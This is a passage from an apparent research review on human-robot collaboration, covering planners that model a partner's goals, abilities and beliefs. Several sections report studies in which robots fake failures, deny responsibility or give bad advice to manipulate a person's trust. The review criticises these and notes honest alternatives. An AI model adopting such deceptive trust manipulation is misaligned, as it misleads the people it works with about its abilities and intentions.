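Failed attempts that show a person what the robot cannot do may be worthwhile if the partners will work together again. Suppose two failed attempts lower the shopper's estimate for sweets from 67% to 40%, as in the earlier counting example. If the team loses two items in those attempts, and would otherwise lose one item in every later round because of her mistake, it gains overall only if it plays at least three more rounds.

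Demonstrations before the task, like the four in Gao and colleagues' study, don't use up turns, but they still take the person's time, and repeating them could become annoying. Reimann and colleagues' proactive robot gave its introduction in every conversation, and ratings dropped sharply among people who were extremely familiar with social robots. This is weak evidence, because the group included only three such people. Still, a robot could easily shorten its introduction for someone who has heard it before.

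A deliberate failure can also mislead the shopper. Failing on purpose with sweets gives her an accurate impression, because the robot would have failed anyway. But the robot succeeds with 80% of yellow cups. Suppose the shopper already has the correct estimate, based on four successes and one failure. If the robot then fails on purpose, her estimate falls to 67%, and she may start taking cups that she should leave to the robot.

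Lee and colleagues note that the robot could avoid a real failure by performing a motion that expresses its inability. This would prevent spills and breakages, but a motion like Kwon and colleagues' can only show that the robot can't do a task. To show that it fails at a task one time in five, the robot would need to make several real attempts or state its failure rate.

Chen and colleagues found that a robot could benefit from leaving someone with a false impression. In one of their table-clearing simulations, a robot that usually dropped the wine glass could also fail on purpose with any object. If the person did not intervene at the start, the robot inferred that she trusted it highly. It then deliberately failed with the bottles to make her more likely to take over when it reached for the glass.

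The false impression protects the glass, which the robot was likely to drop, but it also makes her doubt the robot's ability with bottles. Because the model represents her trust as a single number, the robot could lower her confidence about the glass only by lowering it in general. A robot that could speak could warn her about the glass instead.

### Trust without better beliefs

Some ways of protecting trust do nothing to correct a person's beliefs. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), 227 people watched videos of a humanoid robot that either worked properly or behaved faultily, and either spoke or stayed silent. Speech almost completely prevented the loss of trust that otherwise followed faulty behaviour. The study was about speech in general, which need not include an explanation of the error. If talking makes people overlook faults, they may rely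 on a robot they should watch more closely.

A robot that aimed only to be trusted might have a reason to lie about its failures to people who already trust it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust changes after a failed delivery. Someone with high trust had an 88% chance of keeping it if the robot denied responsibility, 83% if it gave a short explanation, and 67% if it apologised and promised to do better. Denial did not help with people whose trust was already low, who responded best to a long explanation.

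Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. They first assumed that someone who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends. The robot's best plan with such a person was to give bad advice, which lowered her trust further and made her even more likely to do the opposite. Changing what the robot is rewarded for can reduce such incentives.

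Guo and colleagues then gave the robot an extra reward whenever it gained trust, with larger rewards early in the mission. This stopped the manipulation in most situations, but not at the last site, where the robot had no later interactions in which to benefit from trust. When trust started at 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change barely raised the average mission cost. When trust started at 0.33, the change raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but also raised the average mission cost from 768 to 833.

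The manipulation depended on what the robot assumed about people. When it assumed that a distrustful person would ignore it and use her own judgement, it gave honest advice even without the extra reward. The simulation also assumed that the robot gained trust only when its advice turned out to be right. If the robot could gain or keep trust by denying its mistakes, the same reward would encourage denial.

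### Misleading someone for her own good

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, describe a person and a robot setting a table. Both want plates on the table, but each prefers the other to carry them. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one. The person infers that carrying more is hard for the robot, so she fetches the next two herself.

In one version of the example, an open robot carries four plates over two steps, earning a reward of 2.4 while the person earns 4. If it instead brings one plate and then stops, it earns 2.8 while she earns only 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. The deception works because she assumes that the robot is not trying to influence her. In this version, a person who allows for that possibility is not deceived, and the robot carries all four plates. But such suspicion would also give her a reason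 to discount honest demonstrations.

Losey and Sadigh tested a similar idea with ten people who worked with a virtual robot to balance an upright pendulum on a screen. One version of the robot always helped, while the other started by unbalancing the pendulum to get the person more involved. People did more of the work with the second version, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. The second version also misled people about its goal. Both versions had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but participants' agreement that the robot wanted this was 5.60 out of 7 for the first version and 3.45 for the second.

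These participants misjudged the robot's intentions, not its ability, so showing them its strength or reach would not have corrected the mistake. Xie and colleagues' drone study showed that both intentions and ability matter for reliance.

Losey and Sadigh defend this kind of influence by arguing that robots can help too much. A patient relearning to use an arm after a stroke needs to make an effort, and a robot that does all the work may slow her recovery. Misleading actions can also benefit both partners. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way to convince the person to take over, and both did better on their objectives than with the robots that always pushed forward.

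These are good reasons for a robot to hold back, but it can do so without deceiving anyone. A therapist can tell a patient that the robot will help less as she gets stronger, and the patient can agree to this in advance. She would then know that the robot could do more, which matters if she later needs its full help.

A robot can have a reason to mislead a person even when both earn the same reward. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the robot faked failures with the bottles to improve the team's score. Lee and colleagues' planner addresses this problem more directly by including a reward for bringing the person's estimate of the robot's success rates closer to the true rates. But if the robot is wrong about what the person believes, it may use its turns to correct a misconception the person doesn't have.

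## Planning with all three beliefs at once

The shopping robot has to choose between filling the basket, learning about the person and teaching her about itself. Lee and colleagues treat all three as one decision problem, the TICC-POMDP, and wrote a program called TICC-MCP that searches for a good action on each turn.

### The hidden state

The TICC-POMDP combines the contents of the basket, s, with the three unknowns:

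s̄ = (s, θ, ψ, φ)

θ is the person's list. ψ and φ are sets of success and failure counts, one for what she can do and one for what she thinks the robot can do. One possible state is a basket holding two green cups, a list of four yellow cups and five green ones, and particular counts for each partner and type of item.

θ stays the same throughout a round. When a new round begins, the robot goes back to treating all eight lists as equally likely, but ψ and φ carry over. Before the first round, the robot assumes that the person never fails and that she thinks the same of the robot.

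The TICC-POMDP needs few counts because it models ability separately from physics. It is a kind of Bayes-adaptive POMDP, a model in which the agent learns unknown probabilities while it acts. A general Bayes-adaptive POMDP counts how often each action leads from one state to another. In the shopping task, 12 turns and four types of item allow 1,820 baskets. With five robot actions, a full table of basket changes would need about 16.6 million counts. Lee and colleagues need eight counts for what the person can do and eight for what she thinks the robot can do. Their laboratory's code, clear-nus' *TICC-MCP*, includes a note that two entries per action are enough.

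### How one turn changes the state

When the robot considers an action a_R, the model calculates the probability of each possible next state. It multiplies four factors, then adds up the results over everything the person might attempt and every way the attempts might turn out:

Σ P(a_H | s̄, a_R) × P(o_H | a_H; ψ) × P*(o_R | a_R) × P(s′ | s, o_H, o_R)

- P(a_H | s̄, a_R) is the probability that the person attempts a_H after the robot's action.
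- P(o_H | a_H; ψ) is the probability that her attempt succeeds or fails, estimated from the counts in ψ.
- P*(o_R | a_R) is the probability that the robot's attempt succeeds or fails. The star marks its true success rates, which the robot has stored.
- P(s′ | s, o_H, o_R) is the physics of the task, or how the two outcomes change the basket.

The full formula also contains terms that rule out impossible changes. They keep θ the same and add one to the matching count in ψ and φ after each attempt.

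Suppose the robot tries for a yellow cup, with a 0.8 chance of success, and the person is 60% likely to try for one too. Her counts for yellow cups are 3 successes and 1 failure, so the robot expects her to succeed 75% of the time. The probability that both partners try and succeed is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36. In that case, the basket gains two yellow cups, her success count in ψ rises to 4, and the robot's success count in φ rises by one.

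### Failing on purpose and correcting beliefs

In the model, a teaching action is an attempt that always fails. If the robot deliberately fails with a sweet, the basket stays the same and φ gains one failure for sweets.

The robot earns a task reward for matching the list and a calibration reward for bringing the person's beliefs closer to its true success rates. For each action, the calibration reward depends on the overlap between the believed probabilities p and the true probabilities q:

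overlap = Σ min(p, q)

If she believes the robot always succeeds with yellow cups, p is 1.0 for success and 0 for failure, while q is 0.8 and 0.2. The overlap is min(1.0, 0.8) + min(0, 0.2) = 0.8. A belief of 0.6 also gives an overlap of 0.8, so the reward is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size.

At the start, when the robot assumes that she expects it to succeed at everything, the overlap is 1 for green cups and cleaning agent, 0.8 for yellow cups and 0 for sweets. The robot therefore has the most to gain from teaching her about sweets. It receives the calibration reward on every step, so an early lesson increases the reward for more steps than a late one.

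This reward also discourages some misleading lessons. If the robot deliberately fails with a yellow cup and her correct estimate drops from 80% to 67%, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.87. But the robot can still gain by faking a failure when she overestimates its ability, because the reward depends on how accurate her belief is, not on whether the evidence was genuine.

The calibration reward stands in for benefits in later rounds, when a well-informed partner should divide the work better. Its weight relative to the task reward determines how many turns the robot will give up to teach her. Lee and colleagues do not report that weight.

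### Why an exact solution is out of reach

An exact solution would give the robot the best action for every belief it could have. Success and failure counts have no upper limit, so a Bayes-adaptive model has infinitely many states. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) notes that an earlier method could convert such models to finite ones, but the finite models were still very large.

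Even one round of shopping has too many possible sequences to search completely. Each turn can end in nine ways: a success or a failure with one of the four types of item, or no attempt. Twelve turns can therefore unfold in up to 9¹² (about 282 billion) ways, not counting deliberate failures.

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) avoids this by simulating a sample of possible futures and averaging the results. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) points out that POMCP's complexity does not depend on the number of states. Katt and colleagues extended POMCP to Bayes-adaptive models, and TICC-MCP adapts their method to a human partner whose goal is unknown.

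### One turn of TICC-MCP

On each of its turns, the robot's program goes through this cycle:

1. It draws one complete hidden state from its belief, such as a particular list together with particular counts.
2. It simulates both partners taking turns from that state. It draws the robot's successes and failures from the true rates and the person's from ψ, and updates the basket and the counts after each attempt.
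3. When the simulation reaches a sequence of actions that the program has not tried before, it adds that sequence to a search tree. It then finishes the simulation with random actions for both partners.
4. It adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the average value of every action along the way.
5. After thousands of simulations, the robot takes the action with the highest average.
6. The program observes what the person does, keeps the matching branch of the tree and deletes the rest. The next search starts from there.

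In the second step, the program has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. It picks the robot action with the highest score:

score = V + c × √(ln N / n)

V is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 visits, taking a bottle has averaged 0.80 over 90 tries and taking a cup has averaged 0.75 over 10. With c at 0.5, the bottle scores 0.91 and the cup scores 1.09, so the program tries the cup next.

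The simulated person chooses her actions with the same kind of score, but the program keeps a separate average, V_θ, for each list. If taking a sweet is worth 0.9 under one list and 0.3 under another, a shared average of 0.6 would treat her as if she didn't know her own list. The robot doesn't know the list, so it uses a single average across all of them.

As the program runs more simulations, the exploration bonus shrinks and the simulated person settles on the actions that suit her list. She is noisily rational, but the amount of noise depends on how long the program searches. A β fitted to data would instead reflect how people behave.

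The program also uses the tree to infer the goal. Suppose it has run 1,000 simulations with each of two lists, all starting with the same robot action, and the simulated person then took a sweet in 700 simulations with the first list and 100 with the second. If the real person takes a sweet, the program keeps the 800 matching states, of which 87.5% contain the first list. Bayes' rule would give the same answer.

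### What the simulations found

Lee and colleagues compared TICC-MCP with standard POMCP, which inferred the list but had no model of ability and no calibration reward. In each of 50 runs, a simulated person and robot played five learning rounds and then five evaluation rounds, with a new list of 12 or 13 items each time.

The researchers varied the number of search samples from 5,000 to 50,000, the number of item types from two to five, and the number of possible lists from five to ten. In every setting, TICC-MCP earned a higher average reward in the evaluation rounds. The table shows the results with ten lists, five item types and 50,000 samples.

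| Average task reward | Learning rounds | Evaluation rounds |
|---|---|---|
| TICC-MCP | 0.790 | 0.898 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.700 | 0.798 |

Much of the advantage appeared in the learning rounds, which fits the finding that TICC-MCP learned the person's abilities quickly. Standard POMCP had no ability estimates to carry over, but it also improved by about 0.10 between the two stages, so something other than learning about abilities must explain part of the improvement.

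The simulated partners were also unusually well suited to this method. In every version with more than two item types, one partner always succeeded with a given type and the other succeeded at most 10% of the time. With five types, the robot's starting assumption that the person could do everything was badly wrong for three of the five. A robot gains less from learning who is better at what when the partners have similar abilities.

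The two planners differed in both the ability model and the calibration reward, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed. In these simulations, the researchers measured how accurately the robot estimated the list and the person's abilities, but not whether φ moved closer to the robot's true success rates.

### Where φ drops out of the search

The formula for a turn allows the person's choice to depend on the whole hidden state, including φ. A person who thinks the robot can pick up sweets could therefore leave them for it. But the algorithm in Lee and colleagues' appendix does not use φ this way. It chooses the simulated person's action from V_θ and the number of visits, and draws the robot's outcomes from its true success rates.

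V_θ therefore averages over futures in which the robot never picks up a sweet. As simulations accumulate, a simulated person who wants sweets comes to prefer taking them herself, as if she already knew the robot's limits.

This affects how the robot interprets a real person's behaviour. If she leaves the cleaning agent, which the robot can lift, the robot can recognise that she may be leaving it for the robot. But if she leaves the sweets because she wrongly thinks the robot can pick them up, the algorithm cannot consider that explanation, so the robot may misjudge her goal or her abilities.

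It also affects teaching, because the search cannot predict that a lesson about sweets would lead the person to take more of them. Within the simulations, the lesson uses a turn without advancing the shopping, so the robot has a reason to teach only because of the calibration reward. In Chen and colleagues' trust-POMDP, by contrast, trust changes the probability that the person takes over, so the robot can gain from building trust without a separate reward for it.

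The calibration reward could also affect the simulated person's values, because the algorithm uses the same reward total to update V and V_θ. This should make little difference to her choices, since her own attempts do not change φ. A more direct solution would be to calculate each action's value to her using the success rates in φ instead of the true ones. The search would then have to simulate what she expects separately from what will happen.

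### What the robot must know and see

The calibration reward depends on the program having accurate success rates for the robot. Suppose a worn gripper has lowered the robot's success rate with yellow cups from 80% to 60%, but the program still stores 80%. The robot would earn the full reward for teaching the person the outdated rate. The program could update the rate by counting the robot's successes and failures, but the TICC-POMDP treats it as known.

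The robot must also see what the person attempts and how it turns out. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a physical robot that helps a worker. The system turns data from several kinds of sensor into descriptions of the situation. An online POMDP planner then uses these descriptions as uncertain evidence of what the worker intends.

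For φ to be accurate, the person has to see the robot's outcomes too. She needs ultraviolet light to tell whether it has picked up a good yellow cup, and she learns nothing from an attempt she doesn't see. In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025), a kitchen robot tracks what its partner knows about the task. Its planner can choose actions that update her knowledge and so influence which job she does next. TICC-MCP's search lacks this link from belief to behaviour, though the kitchen robot's planner applies it to knowledge about the kitchen, not about the robot's abilities.

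*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) goes further by working out what each partner would believe after different courses of action. The robot can then tell the person something she has missed or prompt her to act. The method is meant for short, face-to-face interactions because considering so many possible beliefs is demanding.

### A person who reasons about the robot

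Lee and colleagues assume that the person follows a fixed policy. They do this to avoid recursive planning, in which the robot plans for a person who is planning for the robot, and so on.

Their search still captures some of this reasoning. V_θ includes the robot's simulated responses, so an action that reveals the person's list can score well because the robot then helps more. But the modeled person's way of choosing never changes, whereas a real person might begin to follow the robot's lead, lose patience with it or give it more to do after seeing it succeed.

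Malik and colleagues explain why planning for a more responsive person takes a lot of computation. In an assistance game, the planner can consider every rule the person might follow, where a rule specifies what she would do under each possible goal. With five choices and eight lists as the possible goals, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 rules. Combining them with the robot's five actions gives almost two million options for a single step.

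Their method reduces this to five by using information the planner already has. Each plan it evaluates specifies how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, so the planner can calculate what she would do under each list and ignore all the other rules. She doesn't have to be perfectly rational, but her choices must depend on values that take the robot's future behaviour into account. That is a demanding assumption for the shopper, who can't predict how the robot will respond without knowing what it can do.

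Another approach is the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), whose hidden state includes a model of the other agent. A level-0 agent does not model its partner, a level-1 agent models a level-0 partner, and a level-2 agent models a level-1 partner. A level-2 robot can therefore consider how a person will adapt to it. Solving an I-POMDP exactly is intractable, so *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) replaces explicit belief updates with training. It first trains simulated partners to adapt to fixed robot policies, then trains the robot with those adaptive partners.

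In tests, the robot played a version of *Overcooked* where two cooks must settle on one of several recipes without talking. With three recipes that everyone could make, it succeeded with 82% of dishes when paired with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 63% when the same neural network had trained only with fixed partners. Five competing designs also did better on average after nested training, so training partners seem to matter at least as much as the network's design.

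In a second version, each partner could make only some of the recipes. The robot learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it to see how its partner reacted. Partners fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps if they could make that type of recipe, and 29 steps if they could not. The robot succeeded 77% of the time, but when its first guess was wrong, it switched to a suitable recipe in 61% of cases and succeeded in only 21% of those. It never succeeded when it did not switch.

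Biswas and colleagues also tested their robot with 25 people. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% under the strongest competing method, and people rated the robot as more adaptive. The teams' success rate tended to rise over the five episodes of each round, but stayed flat under the other method.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a similar hierarchy of training partners, each of which can follow only some of the possible ways to coordinate. Its agent also learns to test what a partner can do and steer the team toward the best option they share. *ConventionPlay* evaluates the method only on small sets of options and leaves open whether it would work with many overlapping ones.

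### Planners that track how the person responds

Natarajan and colleagues addressed the fixed-policy problem more narrowly. They adapted the code for their planner, CORE Robotics Lab's *Bayes-POMCP*, from TICC-MCP, but replaced the shopper's hidden list and abilities with a single unknown, the probability that the person complies with the robot.

The program updates its estimate of compliance during a simulation as well as after real actions, so the robot's actions can make the simulated person more or less willing to comply. When she does not comply, the program assumes that she usually chooses the best action for the goal and occasionally chooses a random one. In simulated frozen-lake games, the program did better than the same kind of search without a model of the person, especially with less skilled players.

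The approach is practical because the person and the robot both know the goal and the reward. It also needs an accurate simulator of the task, which may not exist for work in a home. In Natarajan and colleagues' first study, teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked this style least and preferred a robot that interrupted them and explained why. A planner that maximises only the task score could therefore choose a way of helping that people dislike.

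In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) track what a person thinks the agent knows, a belief more like φ. In their experiment, people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The agent considered several models of its teacher, including ones with biases that a purely Bayesian learner would not have. For example, a biased teacher might keep showing cards that fit the rule and neglect the ones needed to eliminate other rules.

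The agent used the teacher's choice of cards as evidence of what she thought it knew. When it detected a likely mistake, it told her what she seemed to be teaching and which alternative it still considered possible. TICC-MCP's search does not infer the shopper's beliefs about the robot from her choices.

The 30 people in the final analysis chose more informative cards when teaching this agent than when teaching versions that did not track their beliefs. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for both alternatives. The sessions were not significantly shorter, and many participants could not tell the agents apart. Callaghan and colleagues used the I-POMDP only to track beliefs, which avoided the heavier computation of planning with it.

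Biswas and colleagues leave for future work tasks in which only the person knows the goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) addresses such a task, in which a person and a robot build a structure together, each with a private picture of how it should look from one side. The robot knows neither her picture nor how she decides what to do, so it keeps an approximate belief over the pictures compatible with its own. To update that belief from her actions and messages, it needs a model of how she would behave with each possible picture. TICC-MCP gets such a model from V_θ by assuming that the person usually does what works best for her list.

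## What repeated rounds with people have shown

Lee and colleagues tested their planner with people in the shopping task, using a real Fetch robot. They recruited 28 people from a university community, with an average age of 22.8. They randomly assigned 14 to a robot running TICC-MCP and 14 to a robot running standard POMCP, the comparison planner from the simulations.

Each session lasted about an hour. Participants learned the rules and their own success rates, practised with a human demonstrator in the robot's place, and then played five rounds with the robot. The list changed every round, and everyone got the lists in the same order. The robot could hover its arm above the sweets, instead of actually trying to grasp them, to show that it could not pick them up.

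After each round, participants judged whether they or the robot were better at picking up each item, or whether both were equally good. They also rated four statements from 1 to 5: that they trusted the robot to collaborate with them, that it trusted them, that it understood what they could do, and that it could infer their intentions.

Lee and colleagues excluded four people, leaving 24 in the analysis. The table compares the two groups. A positive t means the average was higher with TICC-MCP, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two robots were equally good.

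| Measure | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, rounds 3 to 5 | 3.474 | 0.002 |
| Reward in round 3 | 1.599 | 0.124 |
| Reward in round 4 | 2.881 | 0.009 |
| Reward in round 5 | 1.669 | 0.103 |
| Trust after round 5 | 2.224 | 0.037 |

Participants with the TICC-MCP robot earned more in all three rounds, but the difference was significant on its own only in the fourth round. The average over all three can still differ significantly, because averaging evens out luck with faulty cups and other accidents. The ratings for the other three statements did not differ significantly.

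### How firm these results are

The reward result is the strongest. Lee and colleagues made four comparisons of reward, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The differences in average reward and in fourth-round reward both met it. If the exclusions were split evenly between the two groups, the difference in average reward was about 1.4 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3, so the benefit could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

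Both groups got the same lists in the same order, so each list was used in only one round. This makes it hard to say how the benefit grew. The robots may have differed most in round 4 because of what TICC-MCP had learned by then, or because that round's list depended more on who could pick up what.

The trust result is much weaker. The same correction for four survey questions would set the threshold at 0.0125, and the p-value for trust, 0.037, is above that. Trust may also have risen only because the team was doing better. Ratings of the three statements most closely related to mutual understanding did not clearly differ between the groups, but a study with 12 people per group would fail to detect even a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations more than half the time.

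In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people worked on a shared real-time task with a software agent built on a large language model. When the agent could reason about its partner's state of mind, team performance did not change significantly, but people understood the agent better and felt more understood by it.

Excluding four people also makes the remaining participants' beliefs look more accurate. At the end of the last round, these four answered that the robot was worse than them at picking up the bottle of cleaning agent, which they themselves could not pick up at all. They may have misread the question, since nobody can do worse than a success rate of zero. But their answer is also a plainly wrong belief about the robot's ability, which is close to what the study was designed to measure.

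Excluding the four people could also bias the comparison between the robots. If one robot confused more people, excluding them would hide that fault. Lee and colleagues do not report which robot the four had worked with, or the results with them included.

The evidence that people's beliefs improved is weaker than the evidence about rewards. In the TICC-MCP group, the scores for both ψ and φ rose over the rounds. The rise in ψ shows that the robot learned what its partners could do. The rise in φ is less clear evidence that people learned what the robot could do, because φ is the program's estimate of what the person believes. The program adds to its counts after every robot attempt, so φ tends to move toward the robot's true success rates even if the person isn't paying attention.

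Participants' own comparisons are better evidence, and they did move toward the correct answers, but they are coarse. Someone who thinks the robot gets a good yellow cup every time gives the same correct answer, "better", as someone who knows that it succeeds 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report no test of whether these answers improved more with TICC-MCP than with the comparison robot, and anyone would learn something about either robot by watching it take 30 turns.

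As in the simulations, the comparison robot lacked both the ability model and the calibration reward, so the gain could have come entirely from the robot learning that people could not lift the bottles, while the teaching added nothing or even wasted turns. Two more groups would settle this, one with only the ability model and one with only the calibration reward.

### When abilities change

The study's rules fixed everyone's abilities for the whole hour. At home, a person may recover from an illness, tire by the evening or improve with practice. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) notes that even people's working speed varies with experience and fatigue.

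Simple counting tracks such changes poorly because it gives an attempt from last month the same weight as one from today. Suppose a robot has seen a person with an injured wrist lift a bottle once and fail 11 times, so it estimates her success rate at 8%. Her wrist heals, and she lifts all of the next ten bottles. The robot has now counted 11 successes and 11 failures, so its estimate is only 50%.

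One remedy is to multiply the old counts by a number below 1 before adding each new result. The table shows the estimate as she recovers.

| Successes since recovery | Old counts kept in full | Old counts × 0.9 | Old counts × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

This kind of forgetting comes from research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows that a program that assumes constant rates becomes less effective as the true rates drift, while one that discounts old results still does reasonably well. Bayes' rule can also justify forgetting, since correct updating under a simple model of drift resembles an average that gives older results less weight (*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary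 Bandit Learning*, 2023).

Discounting old counts also makes the estimate less stable. When the program multiplies them by 0.8 each time, the total levels off at five, however long the partners work together. If a person has always succeeded, one failure lowers the estimate of her success rate from 100% to 80%, and a second in a row lowers it to 64%. For the shopper's yellow cups, where her true rate is a constant 50%, the estimate would typically be off by about 17 percentage points, no matter how many attempts she made. With full counts, the typical error would be about 5 points after 100 attempts. The designer therefore has to guess how quickly abilities will change to decide how much to discount old counts.

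A robot that forgets old results only when a new one arrives will also keep an outdated estimate if no new results arrive. Once it believes that the person can't lift bottles, it may take all of them itself, so she never gets to show that her wrist has healed. To avoid this, the tutorial's method fades the counts for untried options toward default values. With defaults of 1 success and 1 failure, and a factor of 0.8, ten turns without an attempt would raise the injured woman's estimated chance of success from 8% to about 33%. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) similarly increases the program's uncertainty about options it has not tried recently.

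When the robot is less certain, it has a reason to leave her a bottle and see what happens. But someone with a permanent limitation would then face the same test again and again. Asking whether her wrist is better would often be kinder, if she can answer.

### Changes in the robot

A software update changes the robot's abilities at a known moment, so the program can replace its stored success rates immediately, but the person's belief about the robot doesn't update automatically. If she has seen the robot fail with sweets 11 times and succeed once, and she weighs all attempts equally, the updated robot would need ten successes in a row to bring her estimate to 50%. Telling her about the update would be much quicker. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends transparent updates and consistent behaviour to maintain trust in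 care robots over time.

Most planners don't model such changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trust-POMDP assumes the robot's abilities stay the same, and suggest adding those abilities to the model's state. Lee and colleagues' planner doesn't model changes in the robot's abilities either, and it gives all the evidence in φ equal weight.

In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), participants worked on a screen-based task with agents whose ability or strategy varied. The order in which the agents performed well or badly affected participants' trust, and the paper suggests that people may give more weight to recent events. If they do, a robot that weighs all events equally would expect an old impression to last longer than it does, and might use turns to correct a belief that the person has already dropped.

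### Telling a new goal from a tired arm

When a person starts to behave differently, the robot also has to work out whether her ability or her goal has changed. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this with a wearable robot that helps move the elbow and wrist. If someone's arm stays lower than the robot expects, she may be aiming for a lower shelf, or her muscles may be tired. The robot should follow her movement if she wants the lower shelf, and lift harder if she is tired.

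The program compares two signals. A persistent push against the robot's help suggests that she wants a different movement. A mismatch between the activity of her muscles, measured by sensors on the skin, and the force her arm produces suggests that her strength has changed. The program then divides the evidence between the two explanations:

α = (T + 0.5 × E₀) / (T + C + E₀)

T is the strength of the signal for a new target, C is the strength of the signal for a change in ability, and E₀ is a small constant that keeps the split near one half when both signals are weak. If T is 0.6, C is 0.2 and E₀ is 0.2, α is 0.7, so the program gives a weight of 0.7 to changing the movement it expects and 0.3 to changing its estimate of her strength. It moves toward this split gradually, so a brief bump has little effect.

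Nine healthy people tested the system by reaching to three heights with three different loads. Its error was 0.017 radians (about 1 degree), compared with 0.041 without the split and 0.127 with a method that assumed a fixed target. After exercise tired the participants' arms, the program's estimates of their ability fell and the robot gave more help at every height.

The estimate of strength also falls when the load gets heavier, because the program does not represent the load separately. The shopper's faulty yellow cups cause the same problem. Even so, Li and colleagues' experiment is unusual in changing both the goal and the ability of real people and checking that the robot responded to each change. It did not examine what the participants believed about the robot.

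### Studies lasting days or weeks

A full test of mutual calibration would follow the same people and robots for weeks, checking the robot's estimates against what each person can do and each person's beliefs against what the robot can do. No published study appears to have done this, at home or in care, and the shopping study appears to have no published replication. Natarajan and colleagues' frozen-lake planner reuses the shopping study's code but estimates only compliance. Tisnikar and colleagues used recordings of *Overcooked* players and tested only what the program inferred about the players.

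Short studies remain common. *The dynamic nature of trust* (2023) criticizes most experiments on trust in robots for involving a single encounter, which cannot show whether trust grows or declines. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, still measured trust only once, at the end of a session of about 30 minutes. Their study was a pilot, and they deliberately ran the robot without a hidden human operator, which makes long studies harder to stage.

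*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people who each walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot in three weekly sessions. When something blocked the way, they could speak to people nearby themselves or press a button to have the robot do it. The table shows how often they chose the robot.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
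|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 48% | 77% | 77% |

On average, nearly all the change came between the first two sessions. In a one-hour experiment, P5 would have looked like someone who prefers to speak for himself, but a week later he left every request to the robot.

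Participants' ratings of the robot's competence showed no consistent trend over the same period. Several people delegated more because the museum was noisy and the robot's voice carried better than theirs. P4 delegated every time because she was uncomfortable asking strangers for help. A robot that estimated φ from how much these people relied on it would therefore have inferred changes in their beliefs that may not have happened.

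Hata and colleagues learned from interviews that participants came to understand the robot's behaviour. At first, some did not understand why it made small movements back and forth in front of an obstacle. Later they recognised that it was searching for a path, and waited for it to find one. The robot had no model of its users, so the study covers only what people learned about the robot.

### In people's homes

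For *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), Yang, Hodgson and colleagues spent twelve days in the home of a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. He controlled a one-armed wheeled robot through sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms. Under manual control, the time he needed to fetch a cup and drink from it fell by about 33 seconds per day over the last seven days.

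His performance also varied for reasons unrelated to practice. After a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several cues while recording signals for the system. The researchers typically had to retrain the program that recognised his gestures twice a day, most often because a sleeve had shifted. A robot that counted only failed commands could mistake a shifted sleeve for a loss of ability, and it would need to restore its old estimate once someone straightened the sleeve. Gradually forgetting old observations does not handle either of these sudden changes well.

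He also seemed to learn the robot's limits. Its vision program once mistook a two-coloured cup for the lid he wanted. Over the following sessions, he started to place objects where the camera could see them and to use more specific names, such as "energy drink" instead of "can". But the researchers measured usability and workload and did not ask what he believed about the robot's abilities.

Other home studies have a similar focus. *Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a study in which one man repeated a task so researchers could track his progress, and answered questions about control and workload. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a five-day home trial that focused on adapting the feeding robot FEAST to two people's preferences. These trials can reveal problems that laboratories miss, but they have too few participants to show how common those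 problems are.

### Repeated sessions in the laboratory

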